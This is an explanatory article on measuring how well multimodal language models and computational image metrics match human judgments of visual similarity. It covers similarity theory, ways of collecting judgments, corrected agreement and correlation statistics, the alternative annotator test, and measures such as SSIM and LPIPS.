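# Can multimodal language models stand in for people in judging how similar images look?

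## What people judge when they judge visual similarity

Visual similarity is how alike two images look to a person. Psychologists collect judgments of it to learn how people organise what they see. Engineers collect them to test image search or to check whether an edited picture has stayed close to its original. The judgments usually come from paid participants, and large sets are slow and expensive to gather. A multimodal large language model (MLLM), often called a vision-language model, takes images and text and answers in text, so it can answer the same questions. Whether its answers can stand in for people's depends partly on what people are doing when they answer.

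*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture of a cow statue and several candidates that each resemble it in some way. Suppose one candidate matches the statue in colour but not in pose, and another matches it in pose but not in colour. Which one a viewer calls more similar will depend on whether they attend to colour or pose, and neither choice is a mistake. If 60 of 100 viewers pick the colour match, this shows that those 60 gave more weight to colour, not that the other 40 misperceived anything. If viewers are asked specifically about similarity in colour, the first candidate is the clear answer.

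### Features, order and context

The classic account of this flexibility comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). Most theorists before him had treated objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between the points. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tversky doubted that similarity obeys either rule. His example against the second was that Jamaica is like Cuba in location, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike.

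In place of points, Tversky described each object as a set of features. His contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a,b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

where A and B are the feature sets of the two objects. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The function f measures how salient the features are, while θ, α and β set the weight of each term. In the cow example, colour sits in the shared term for one candidate and in the distinctive terms for the other, so the winner depends on how salient colour is next to pose. Tversky held that these weights change with the task and with the other objects in view. He also noted that people sometimes find overall similarity hard to judge when figures vary in both colour and shape, and fall back on one of the two.

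The model allows one object to be more similar to a second than the second is to the first. If the features of the first-named object weigh more than those of the second (α > β), a minor object will seem more like a prominent one than the reverse. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea." Ratings by separate groups of students tended the same way for pairs of countries and pairs of geometric figures. But in the later *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) asked 84 students to rate pairs of countries and animals and found no reliable difference between the two directions. They found asymmetric ratings only in a last attempt, when the same people rated pairs in both directions. Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many settings, and most collections of image judgments rely on it.

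Context had a larger effect in Tversky's data. He showed people a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most like it. When the three were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose one of the smiling faces. When he replaced the other smiling face with a second frowning one, the shares for those two faces changed to 12% and 80%. Tversky concluded that the replacement changed how people grouped the faces, and therefore which features mattered.

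Another possible explanation is that the new face in the second set splits the vote. People who think a neutral face resembles a frown now have two frowns to choose between, so each frown gets fewer choices even if nobody's judgment of similarity has changed. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, reran the studies with larger samples and had people rank the options as well as choose among them. Ranking removes the vote-splitting. The choices reproduced Tversky's pattern, with an average effect of 4.75%, but the pooled rankings showed no sign of an effect beyond vote-splitting. Under either explanation, the share of people who choose an image depends on the other options, so a fair comparison gives the model the same set of options that people had.

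### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that "A is similar to B" means almost nothing until someone specifies in what respect, because any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) gave a partial answer in *Respects for Similarity*, arguing that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they are judged similar.

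Their first experiment used drawings with two possible readings. One showed a comb-like shape whose last bump could count as a prong or as part of the base. Each of 24 students saw it beside either a shape with exactly three prongs or a shape with exactly four, and listed what the pair had in common and how they differed. Students tended to describe the ambiguous shape as having three prongs in the first pairing and four in the second. Across 17 such sets, an average of 15.75 descriptions per set matched the reading of the neighbouring picture, while 4.86 matched the opposite reading. So people sometimes settle on an image's features only while comparing it with another. *On the similarity of features* makes a related argument against Tversky, that nobody can list the features in advance and compute similarity from them, because people identify features by noticing similarities.

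These judgments are still not arbitrary. Medin and colleagues point out that people agree fairly well when they rate similarity, and that an overall judgment is useful because it combines many properties. Someone who knows only that two things match in colour can infer little else about them. It is therefore reasonable to ask a judge either how similar two images are overall, leaving the weighting to the judge, or how similar they are in a particular aspect, such as colour, pose or lighting.

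### Fine detail, layout and category

Images can also differ at several scales, from fine detail to layout to category. Two copies of one photograph may differ only in blur, grain, compression marks or other fine detail. Two photographs of the same dog may differ in layout, with the dog sitting in one and lying at the edge of the frame in the other. Images of a dog and a cat in matching poses differ in category. Computational similarity measures are fixed procedures that calculate a similarity score for two images. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) groups the common ones in roughly this way, with SSIM and LPIPS at the level of detail and DreamSim built to cover layout and pose.

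People mix different levels of similarity unless asked to separate them, and perhaps even then. *Learning an Adaptation Function to Assess Image Visual Similarities* (2022) uses more than 6,000 pairs that people proposed as look-alikes on visual grounds, ignoring category. The matches drew on colour, texture, shape and layout together. Instructions can steer people towards one kind of similarity. In one version of the task in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, people chose the two items "most similar in appearance", with a suggestion to think about size, colour and shape. In another, they chose by conceptual similarity, with a suggestion to think about what each item is for.

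Many well-known datasets gave people no such guidance. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) notes that two large public collections of human similarity judgments reflect what objects are as well as how they look, and treats neither as a pure measure of visual similarity. In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) tested a crude rule on six sets of photographs, counting two images as fully similar if they had the same label and fully dissimilar if they did not. On average, the rule explained 31% of the variance in people's judgments. A model can therefore match people's judgments partly by naming the objects correctly, regardless of how it judges their appearance.

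### Four ways to collect judgments

The most direct method is the pairwise rating, in which a person sees two images and rates their similarity, say from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). This gives a value for each pair, but the judge has to use the scale consistently from the first pair to the last, and two judges may use it differently. For this reason, Wang and colleagues collect only relative comparisons from people.

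In an odd-one-out task, the judge sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. A random guess matches any given answer one time in three. The judge doesn't have to rate similarity on a scale, but each answer shows only that one pair seemed closer than the other two possible pairs. To get a similarity value for a pair, researchers show it with many different third images and count how often people pick the third image as the odd one out, as *From photos to sketches* describes. Participants in that study got no guidance on what to base their choices on. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, the instructions explained that participants could choose by either meaning or appearance, and each person completed 330 trials with up to 15 seconds for each.

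In a two-alternative forced choice, the format of the cow example, people see a reference and two candidates and choose the candidate more like the reference, so chance is one in two. Which properties people compare depends heavily on what the alternative is. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome to be like moonstone when the alternative was paper, but unlike it when the alternative was tin. The wording may also matter, because an odd-one-out question asks for the most different image and a forced choice asks for the most similar. Tversky found that judgments of similarity and difference are not always opposites. Most people in one group said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, yet most people in another group said the two Germanies were more different. He proposed that people attend more to shared features when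 they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

Spatial arrangement gathers many judgments at once by having a judge move images around a surface so that similar ones lie close together. The distances fill in a similarity matrix, a table with a value for every pair. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) uses such data for 64 images, which make 2,016 pairs. But the judge has to keep the whole set in mind and fit every kind of similarity onto a flat surface. An image that matches one image in colour and another in shape cannot sit next to both if those two belong far apart, which is the same problem as in Tversky's Jamaica example.

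### The cost of pairs

A set of n images contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images. Ten images make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, studied 360 photographs of rocks, which make 64,620 pairs. These counts assume that the order of images within a pair does not matter, and testing both orders would double them.

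Participants in *Camera Obscurer* (2019) took 8.71 seconds on average to choose which of two images looked more like a third. At that pace, one judgment for each rock pair would take about 156 hours and cost about $1,560 before fees, at the $10 an hour that Wang and colleagues aimed to pay. One judgment per pair is very little given how much people differ, and ten per pair would cost about $15,600. The time and expense limited the existing human data for the rocks, in which most pairs had only one or two ratings. Sanders and colleagues suspect that the resulting noise lowered the match between people and models on individual pairs.

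The number of possible triplets grows even faster. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* used 45 objects and divided the 14,190 possible triplets into 43 batches. The 360 rocks would give about 7.7 million triplets.

### Putting the question to a model

A multimodal language model can take both images and the question in a single input. Software cuts each image into small patches, and one part of the model turns each patch into a list of numbers that the rest of the model can process together with the words. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the answer comes from those probabilities.

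For the rocks, Sanders and colleagues told each model that it was assisting in a study, described a scale from 1 to 9, and asked "how visually similar are these two rocks?" They asked for a single number with no explanation, and most of the models returned a whole number. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the researchers also retrieved the probabilities of the leading answers and took a weighted mean, which separates pairs that would otherwise tie. If the model gives 6 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30%, the rating becomes 6.3.

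Wang and colleagues placed three images side by side and asked which differed most in a given aspect, allowing only "left", "middle" or "right" as answers. They averaged the results over all six orders of the images because models can favour a position regardless of what the images show. They also derived choices from ratings. The model scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and the image outside the highest-scoring pair counted as the most different.

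Similarity can also be measured by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents images. The network processes each image separately, and a formula then measures the distance or angle between the two lists. Comparing every pair among 360 images takes only 360 passes through the network, whereas an MLLM needs 64,620 questions. But an ordinary image embedding is fixed before the comparison, so it cannot change with the neighbouring image, as the count of prongs did for the students in Medin and colleagues' study. It also gives the same distance whether the user cares about colour or pose. Some newer embedding models accept a named aspect along with the image, but they still process each image without reference to the other. An MLLM with both images in its input could in principle adjust to the pair and to the question, though experiments are needed to show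 whether it adjusts as people do.

### A proxy and a theory of perception

A proxy is a source of judgments that researchers use in place of people's. It has to give the answers people would give to the same question, and it has to work on images nobody has judged yet, because otherwise researchers would still need to collect human judgments. Marjieh and colleagues built one proxy by asking crowd workers to describe each photograph and using BERT, a language model from 2018, to compare the descriptions. After being fitted to human judgments, the proxy explained 69% of the variance on the images used for the fit but only 46% on held-out images.

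A proxy does not have to see as people do to be good enough for some purposes. The one built from workers' descriptions is not a model of vision, because it processed only their sentences and never the images. When the researchers combined the descriptions with short labels for the objects, the result predicted similarity judgments of held-out images better, on average, than features from an image-recognition network did.

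Sanders and colleagues go further, arguing that MLLMs' ratings recover the dimensions along which people perceive rocks, such as lightness and grain size. This claim concerns how the models organise their judgments internally, so it needs more evidence than matching answers. Someone who only wants a proxy for human judgments can leave the question open, but without reason to think that the model and people judge in the same way, good agreement on rocks is weak grounds for trusting the model on faces or furniture. Before relying on the model, it is safer to collect a modest number of human judgments on the images and question at hand, from the kind of people whose judgments matter, and test the model against them.

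## How agreement between a model and people is measured

A score for how well a model matches human judgments means little without something to compare it with. People looking at the same images often disagree, so even a good model will not match all of them. How closely a model can match people depends on how much they agree with each other, and a small sample of judgments gives only a rough estimate of that agreement.

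### Scoring choices

For a forced choice or an odd-one-out task, the usual score is the agreement rate, the probability that a randomly drawn person made the same choice as the model. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced the similarity measure LPIPS, gives the example of five people who split four to one on an item. A model that picks the more popular image scores 0.80, and a model that picks the other image scores 0.20. The agreement rate for a whole test is the average over its items.

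Human consensus, the probability that two people's choices on the same item match, is the natural reference point. Wang and colleagues compute it by squaring each option's share of the votes and adding the squares. Suppose five people look for the odd one out among three images, and three pick the left image, one the middle and one the right. A model that picks the left image has an agreement rate of 0.60 on this item, and the consensus is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.

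That consensus figure is too high because squaring the shares amounts to drawing one of the five votes, putting it back and drawing again. One time in five, the second draw picks the same person's vote, which always counts as agreement. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to draw two different people's votes in order, and in 3 × 2 = 6 of them both votes are for the left image. The middle and right images got one vote each, so they add no agreeing pairs. Two different people therefore agree with probability 6/20, or 0.30.

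The same reasoning gives a general correction. With n votes, the chance of drawing the same person twice is 1/n. The raw figure P combines certain agreement in that fraction of draws with the real agreement C in the rest:

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)·C

Solving for C gives

C = (nP − 1)/(n − 1)

The corrected value for the item above is (5 × 0.44 − 1)/4 = 0.30. If the raw 0.44 had come from 100 votes, the correction would only lower it to 0.434. When the number of votes varies between items, researchers should correct each item before averaging.

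With five votes, the error is large enough to mislead. If people guess at random among three images, any two of them agree a third of the time, but the raw consensus from five votes averages 46.7%, which looks like modest agreement. Wang and colleagues report a raw consensus of 67.5% for the odd-one-out items in their million-judgment dataset. Those items have about 4.7 votes each, so the corrected figure is roughly 59%. The agreement rate needs no correction because the model is not one of the voters. Comparing it with an uncorrected consensus therefore makes the model look worse, relative to people, than it is.

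### Why consensus is not a ceiling

A model can score higher than human consensus, even when that consensus is calculated correctly, although researchers often present it as the best score a model could get. The LPIPS paper labels it the "human ceiling", and *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) calls a consensus of 73.9% the "human upper bound". If 60% of a large population would pick the left image and 20% would pick each of the two others, two random people agree 44% of the time, but a model that always picks the left image agrees with a random person 60% of the time. The model scores higher because it never picks one of the less popular images, as some people do.

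The highest agreement score a model can actually reach is the average share of votes that go to the most popular answer. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) reports a raw consensus of 73.1% and a maximum of 79.7% for BAPPS, the collection of judgments about distorted image patches that came with LPIPS. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) breaks BAPPS down by type of distortion and finds a gap between consensus and maximum for each type. For traditional distortions, the consensus is 80.8% and the maximum is 85.8%.

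BAPPS has five votes per test item, so the correction lowers its consensus from 73.1% to about 66.4%. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 68.8%. That is below the raw human figure but above the corrected one, which means the model agrees with a random person slightly more often than another person would.

Having only a few votes per comparison also inflates the maximum score. If five people each flip a coin to choose between two images, the larger side gets 69% of the votes on average, but no model could predict more than half of their choices on average. Part of the gap between a model's score and the 79.7% maximum is therefore due to chance, and improving the model would not close that part.

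*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses another human reference. It holds out one participant at a time and checks whether that person's answer matches the majority of the others. On the item with votes of 3, 1 and 1, this gives 0.60, twice the corrected consensus, C. The fair comparison is C if a model is scored by its match with individual voters, and the held-out figure if it is scored against the majority answer.

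### Scoring ratings

When people rate pairs on a scale, exact matches are rare and less informative. The standard method is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists developed to compare brain recordings with each other and with computer models. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) applied it directly to ratings from people and language models. The researcher fills in one similarity matrix from people's ratings and another from the model's, with the items in the same order. Each matrix contains every pair twice, so the researcher keeps one half of each, writes it out as a list and correlates the two lists. For 67 items, each list has 2,211 values.

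Ogg and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the order from lowest to highest. A result of 1 means that the model and people put the pairs in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The method needs only the answers, so it works for a commercial model whose internal workings are secret. It also works for embeddings. (Researchers can draw the same matrices as maps, using a technique called multidimensional scaling.)

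Ranks are useful because one judge's 6 may be another's 7. They can also hide a difference that matters. Suppose four images make six pairs, with these ratings on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Pair | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8 | 9.0 |
| A–C | 6 | 8.8 |
| B–C | 5 | 8.6 |
| A–D | 3 | 8.4 |
| B–D | 2 | 8.2 |
| C–D | 1 | 8.0 |

The rank correlation is 1. But an engineer who treats any pair rated 6 or higher as a near-duplicate to remove would flag two pairs using people's ratings and all six using the model's. Anyone who plans to use the rating values, not just their order, should also report the average difference between model and human ratings and compare how often the model and people use each part of the scale.

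The opposite problem appears in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), where experts rated how consistent machine-written summaries were with the original articles. The experts gave the top score of 5 in 89% of cases, while most of the models gave it only about 30% of the time. A judge that always answered 5 would match the experts' scores very often but could not tell a good summary from a bad one. It is worth reporting correlation, which would reveal this failure, along with average error, which reveals the problem with the model in the table.

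A model that rates similarity in whole numbers from 1 to 9 will give hundreds of image pairs the same score. When some of the models being compared produce ties like these, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* recommends a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a. For every two image pairs, it checks whether the model and people rank them in the same order. Ties earn no credit, so a model that gives many pairs the same score is less likely to beat a more detailed and more accurate one.

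### Noise and averaging

Human ratings are noisy because people lose concentration, use the scale inconsistently and change their minds. This noise lowers the correlation with any model, however good. If researchers know how noisy the ratings are, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise.

They start from the reliability of each set of ratings, which is the correlation they would expect if they repeated the whole exercise. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.55 with people's. The human ratings have a reliability of 0.50, because only one or two people rated each pair. The model's ratings have a reliability of 0.95, because it gives almost the same answers each time. The estimate is then

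corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability) = 0.55 / √(0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.80

By the same formula, even a model that perfectly reproduced people's underlying judgments, with no noise of its own, would correlate with these ratings at only √0.50, or about 0.71.

Researchers can estimate the reliability of the human ratings by dividing the raters at random into two halves, averaging the ratings within each half and correlating the two sets of averages. This correlation understates the reliability of the full group because each half has only half the raters. The Spearman-Brown formula adjusts for this by estimating the full group's reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. For example, halves that correlate at 0.33 imply a reliability of about 0.50. A single random split can give an unrepresentative result. *Temporal dynamics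 of visual representations in the infant brain*, which applies the method to brain recordings, averages the result over 100 splits.

The corrected figure is an estimate that can be very inaccurate when reliability is low. If the human reliability in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.50, the formula would give 1.03, but a real correlation cannot exceed 1. It is best to report the observed correlation, the reliabilities and the corrected figure together.

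A deeper problem is that the correction counts real differences of judgment between people as noise. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, most participants' similarity matrices resembled one another, but one participant's differed from the rest. That person reported having arranged the objects by shape instead of by category, which is a sensible reading of the task, and might well have arranged them the same way a week later. A corrected correlation of 0.80 therefore describes the match with the average judgment of a very large group, and individual members of that group may still judge differently.

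Averaging over raters raises correlations for the same reason. In Ogg and colleagues' data on word pairs, two people's ratings typically correlated at about 0.50, while GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.74 with the average of all eight people. The gap between these figures overstates how much more typical the model was than a person, because the average of eight people is much less noisy than one person's ratings and everyone correlates better with it. If any two people correlate at 0.50, a ninth person should correlate at about 0.67 with the average of the other eight. Comparing the model's 0.74 with 0.67 is fairer and leaves a much smaller gap.

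When researchers average similarity ratings by category, they measure agreement about categories rather than individual images. Ten photographs each of chairs, dogs and cars make 435 pairs. If researchers average the ratings for each combination of categories, such as dog–car or dog–dog, only six values remain. A model could match those six values well just by recognising the objects, and still be unable to tell which two dogs look most alike. Correlating all 435 pairs does not fully solve this, because the large differences between categories can dominate the result. It is safest to report correlations within and between categories separately.

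### Average, individual, spread and conclusion

A model can give the majority's answer without showing how much people disagree. In the cow statue example, 60 of 100 viewers went by colour and 40 by pose. A model that always picks the colour match would agree with the majority, and with a randomly chosen viewer 60% of the time, but its answers would not show that 40% of viewers disagree. A study using this model would correctly identify which candidate most people find closer, but would get the number of people who go by colour wrong.

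Researchers can compare the model's judgments with those of the average person, using the majority choice or the mean rating. This is enough for many engineering purposes. For example, a search engine that shows everyone the same results can at best suit most of them.

To measure how well a model matches a typical individual's ratings, researchers usually correlate the model's matrix with each person's matrix separately and average the results, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes. The scores will be lower than for the group average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains how to estimate a range for the best achievable score. The top of the range is the score of the single matrix that fits everyone best, which no model can beat. Researchers find the bottom by fitting a matrix to all but one of the people and testing it on the person left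 out. A model that scores within the range is about as good as the data can show.

The agreement rate doesn't measure how well a model predicts the spread of people's opinions, because it depends only on the model's top choice. Suppose five people split three to two, and one model gives the more popular choice a probability of 60% while another gives it 99%. Both get the same agreement rate, but a three-to-two split in that direction would occur about 35% of the time if the first model were right about people, and about 0.1% of the time if the second were. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) scores similarity measures by the probability they assign to people's actual votes. Researchers can read an MLLM's probabilities directly if its maker reveals them, or estimate them from repeated runs. Repeated runs of one model often vary much less than people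 do, so these estimates also need to be checked against people's judgments.

Whether a study reaches the same conclusion with a model as with people depends on the direction of the model's errors as well as their number. Suppose researchers compare two image editors on 100 photographs, and most people judge that editor A stayed closer to the original on 55 of them. One model matches the majority on 90 photographs, but all ten of its errors favour editor B, so A wins on only 45 and the result is reversed. Another model matches the majority on only 70, but its 30 errors are split evenly between the editors, so A still wins on 55 and the conclusion is right even though the model is less accurate.

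Researchers can correct for one-sided errors if they have some human judgments. Calderon and colleagues point to a group of statistical methods for this, including prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the model judges every item and people judge a random sample. The researcher measures the average difference between people and the model on the sample, then adds it to the model's overall result. If the model picks editor A in 45% of 2,000 comparisons, but people chose A ten percentage points more often than the model did on a sample of 200, the corrected estimate is 55%. The sample also determines how uncertain that estimate is. A study that uses this approach still needs some human judgments, but fewer than it would without the model.

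### The alternative annotator test

None of these scores comes with a standard for how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer to whether the model would be as good a choice as hiring another person. They compare the model with each annotator (a person who labels or rates the items) to see which better represents the other annotators, rather than setting a fixed pass mark.

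The test needs at least three annotators who have all judged the same items. The researcher excludes one annotator and, for each item, scores how well that person's answer and the model's answer each match the remaining annotators' answers. For choices, the score is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same answer, and for ratings, it is based on the distance from their ratings. Suppose three people choose left, left and right, and the model chooses left. If the researcher excludes the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model wins. If the researcher excludes the first person, the model and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie and both get credit.

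For each annotator, this gives the proportion of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the proportion on which the person did at least as well as the model. Because the model is much cheaper, Calderon and colleagues allow its proportion to fall short of the person's by a margin, ε. They suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. A statistical test then checks whether the shortfall is reliably smaller than ε, with an adjustment for running the test once per annotator. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

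Suppose that on 100 items, the model does better than one crowd worker on 15, does worse on 20 and ties on 65. The model does at least as well as the worker on a proportion of 0.80 of the items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 0.85. The shortfall of 0.05 is inside the margin of 0.1, but with only 100 items its standard error is about 0.06. The true shortfall could easily be larger than the margin, so the model does not pass against this worker. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were often enough with a margin of 0.2, while a margin of 0.1 typically took 100 to 150.

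They also proved that a model would always do at least as well as every annotator if it gave the majority choice on each item, or the mean when the answers are ratings. The test therefore favors agreement with the group, and a model can pass without ever matching a minority view. The test is also easier to pass when the annotators are careless, so researchers should report how well the annotators agreed with each other. When nearly all the answers are the same, as with the summaries, a model can pass by always giving the common answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer answers in such cases.

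In their own experiments with models from 2024, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. In one of the datasets, students rated photographs of skin lesions. All the models that could take images passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border. A pass on one kind of feature is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another, even with the same images.

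The test is hard to use for image similarity because it needs a group of people who have all judged the same items, and in most large collections each crowd worker judges only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version without that requirement. A computer draws a random sample of the items, takes three human answers for each and measures how well the answers agree beyond what chance would produce. It then replaces one of the three answers with the model's and measures again. The computer repeats this several hundred times, and the researcher checks whether the replacement lowered agreement by no more than a small margin in at least 95% of the samples. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so if agreement among people is 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in the mixed groups may fall to 0.45.

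Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. Even with each model's best prompting method, models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One of the image datasets, which contains photographs in ten categories, had known correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer. Similarity judgments often have no right answer, and in those cases a pass shows only that the model's judgments are in line with the group's.

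A pass is informative only when people agree reasonably well with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the margin grows as people disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also provide a stricter version for researchers who care about the spread of opinion, in which a model fails if it makes the group agree too much.

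### Validating a proxy on one's own images

Suppose a furniture shop with 2,000 photographs wants an MLLM to decide which of two chairs looks more like a third, so that the shop can recommend alternatives when a chair is out of stock. The shop should first decide what score would be good enough, because almost any score can seem acceptable after the test.

The shop then builds 200 items, each with a reference chair and two candidates, and uses each photograph only once. The candidates should be about as hard to tell apart as the ones the model will face in practice. If the model will mostly compare chairs of similar style, a test that compares armchairs with bar stools will overstate how well it agrees with people. Five customers judge each item, giving 1,000 choices. At the pace and pay assumed for the rock photographs, this takes about two and a half hours of people's time and costs about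 $24 before fees.

The shop should run the prompt on these 200 items only once, after settling its wording on a separate set of perhaps 50. Its own unpublished photographs are also a better test than a public benchmark. Wang and colleagues note that the training data of some recent models include well-known similarity benchmarks, and a model may do better on those than on images it was not trained on.

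The shop should also test an image embedding on the same 200 items. An embedding costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, so the MLLM is worth using only if it does better. Suppose the MLLM has an agreement rate of 0.70 and the embedding 0.65, while the raw consensus is 0.70. With five votes per item, the corrected consensus is about 0.63, so both agree with a random customer slightly more often than another customer would. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between them, the shop can draw 200 items at random from its 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results might run from 0.01 to 0.09. The MLLM is probably better, but perhaps by only one percentage point, so the shop may reasonably prefer the embedding.

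The calculation changes if images appear in more than one pair. If customers rate all 780 pairs of 40 chairs, each chair appears in 39 pairs. When the model misjudges one chair because of odd lighting, all 39 of that chair's ratings may be wrong, so an interval that counts the 780 pairs as independent will be much too narrow. The shop should instead draw 40 chairs at random with repeats, keep the pairs among them except any pair of a chair with itself, and recalculate the correlation. If it wants the result to hold for other customers as well as other chairs, it should also draw the customers at random in each round. To test whether the model's ratings are related to people's at all, the shop should shuffle the names of the chairs in one matrix rather than the individual ratings, as *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* does with its images.

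As a last step, the shop can produce recommendations for the test chairs once from customers' choices and once from the model's, and see how often they differ. It should also keep the 200 items so it can retest the model, because companies update their models often and an updated model may judge chairs differently.

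## Computational similarity measures and how far they match people

The embedding that the furniture shop tested is one of several computational measures an MLLM has to outperform. The oldest compare pixels, and newer ones compare numbers that a neural network calculates from each image. These measures are sensitive to different kinds of change, so one that matches people's judgments well on compressed photographs may match them badly on photographs of different chairs.

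### Pixel error and SSIM

The simplest measure is mean squared error. It takes the difference in brightness between each pixel in one image and the pixel at the same position in the other, squares it, and averages the results:

MSE(x,y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of pixels. Engineers often convert it to peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10·log₁₀(M²/MSE), with M the largest possible pixel value. PSNR rises as the error falls, so the two measures always put candidates in the same order.

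Suppose an image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1), and the pattern is shifted one pixel to the right. A viewer would not notice, and *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) uses a one-pixel shift as its example of a difference too small to see. But every black pixel now lines up with a white one, so every difference is 1 and the mean squared error (MSE) is 1, the highest possible value. A plain grey image, with 0.5 everywhere, differs from the original by 0.5 at each pixel. Its MSE is 0.25, so by this measure it is much closer to the original than the shifted stripes are.

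A strong blur would also turn the stripes into the grey image. Blur is a well-known weakness of pixel error because it changes an image a lot for people but adds little to the error. The problem with shifts is smaller when the stripes are wider. If each stripe is ten pixels wide, the shift changes only one pixel in ten, so the MSE is 0.1 and the shifted image is correctly measured as closer to the original than the grey one. In photographs, the problem is therefore worst in fine texture such as grass, hair or woven cloth.

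SSIM, the structural similarity index from 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For each window, it uses the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² (how much the brightness varies) and the covariance σxy (whether the two windows are bright and dark in the same places):

SSIM(x,y) = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The terms with C₁ compare brightness, and the terms with C₂ compare contrast and structure together. Both constants are small and prevent division by a number near zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over windows. Brightening a photograph evenly, so that the mean in a window rises from 0.5 to 0.6, doesn't change the variance or covariance, so SSIM falls only to about 0.98.

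SSIM still fails on the shifted stripes. In a window with equal numbers of black and white pixels, both versions have a variance of 0.25, but their covariance is −0.25 because the pixels are always opposite, so the score is close to −1. The grey image has no variance and scores about 0, so SSIM also rates it as more similar to the original than the shifted stripes are. A popular extension, multi-scale SSIM, repeats the comparison of contrast and structure on smaller and smaller versions of the images, so that coarse layout counts as well as fine detail.

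### LPIPS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network that its makers trained for another purpose, usually naming the objects in photographs. AlexNet, from 2012, is one example. Each layer of such a network lays a grid over the image and produces a list of numbers for each position, describing features such as edges and textures nearby. LPIPS runs both images through the network, rescales every list to the same length, and subtracts the lists at matching positions. It then multiplies each difference by a weight, squares and adds the results, averages over positions and sums over layers:

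d(x,x₀) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡₕw − ŷˡ₀ₕw)‖²

Here Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the grid at layer l, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the rescaled lists for the two images, wₗ is the set of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgments in the BAPPS dataset. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* describes the task: people saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour changes, small shifts and flaws introduced by neural networks that process images. The dataset contains about 484,000 of these choices. The researchers used small patches because they rarely show a whole object, so people have less room to disagree about what to compare. LPIPS therefore captures differences in fine detail, and its training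 data contain almost nothing about pose or category.

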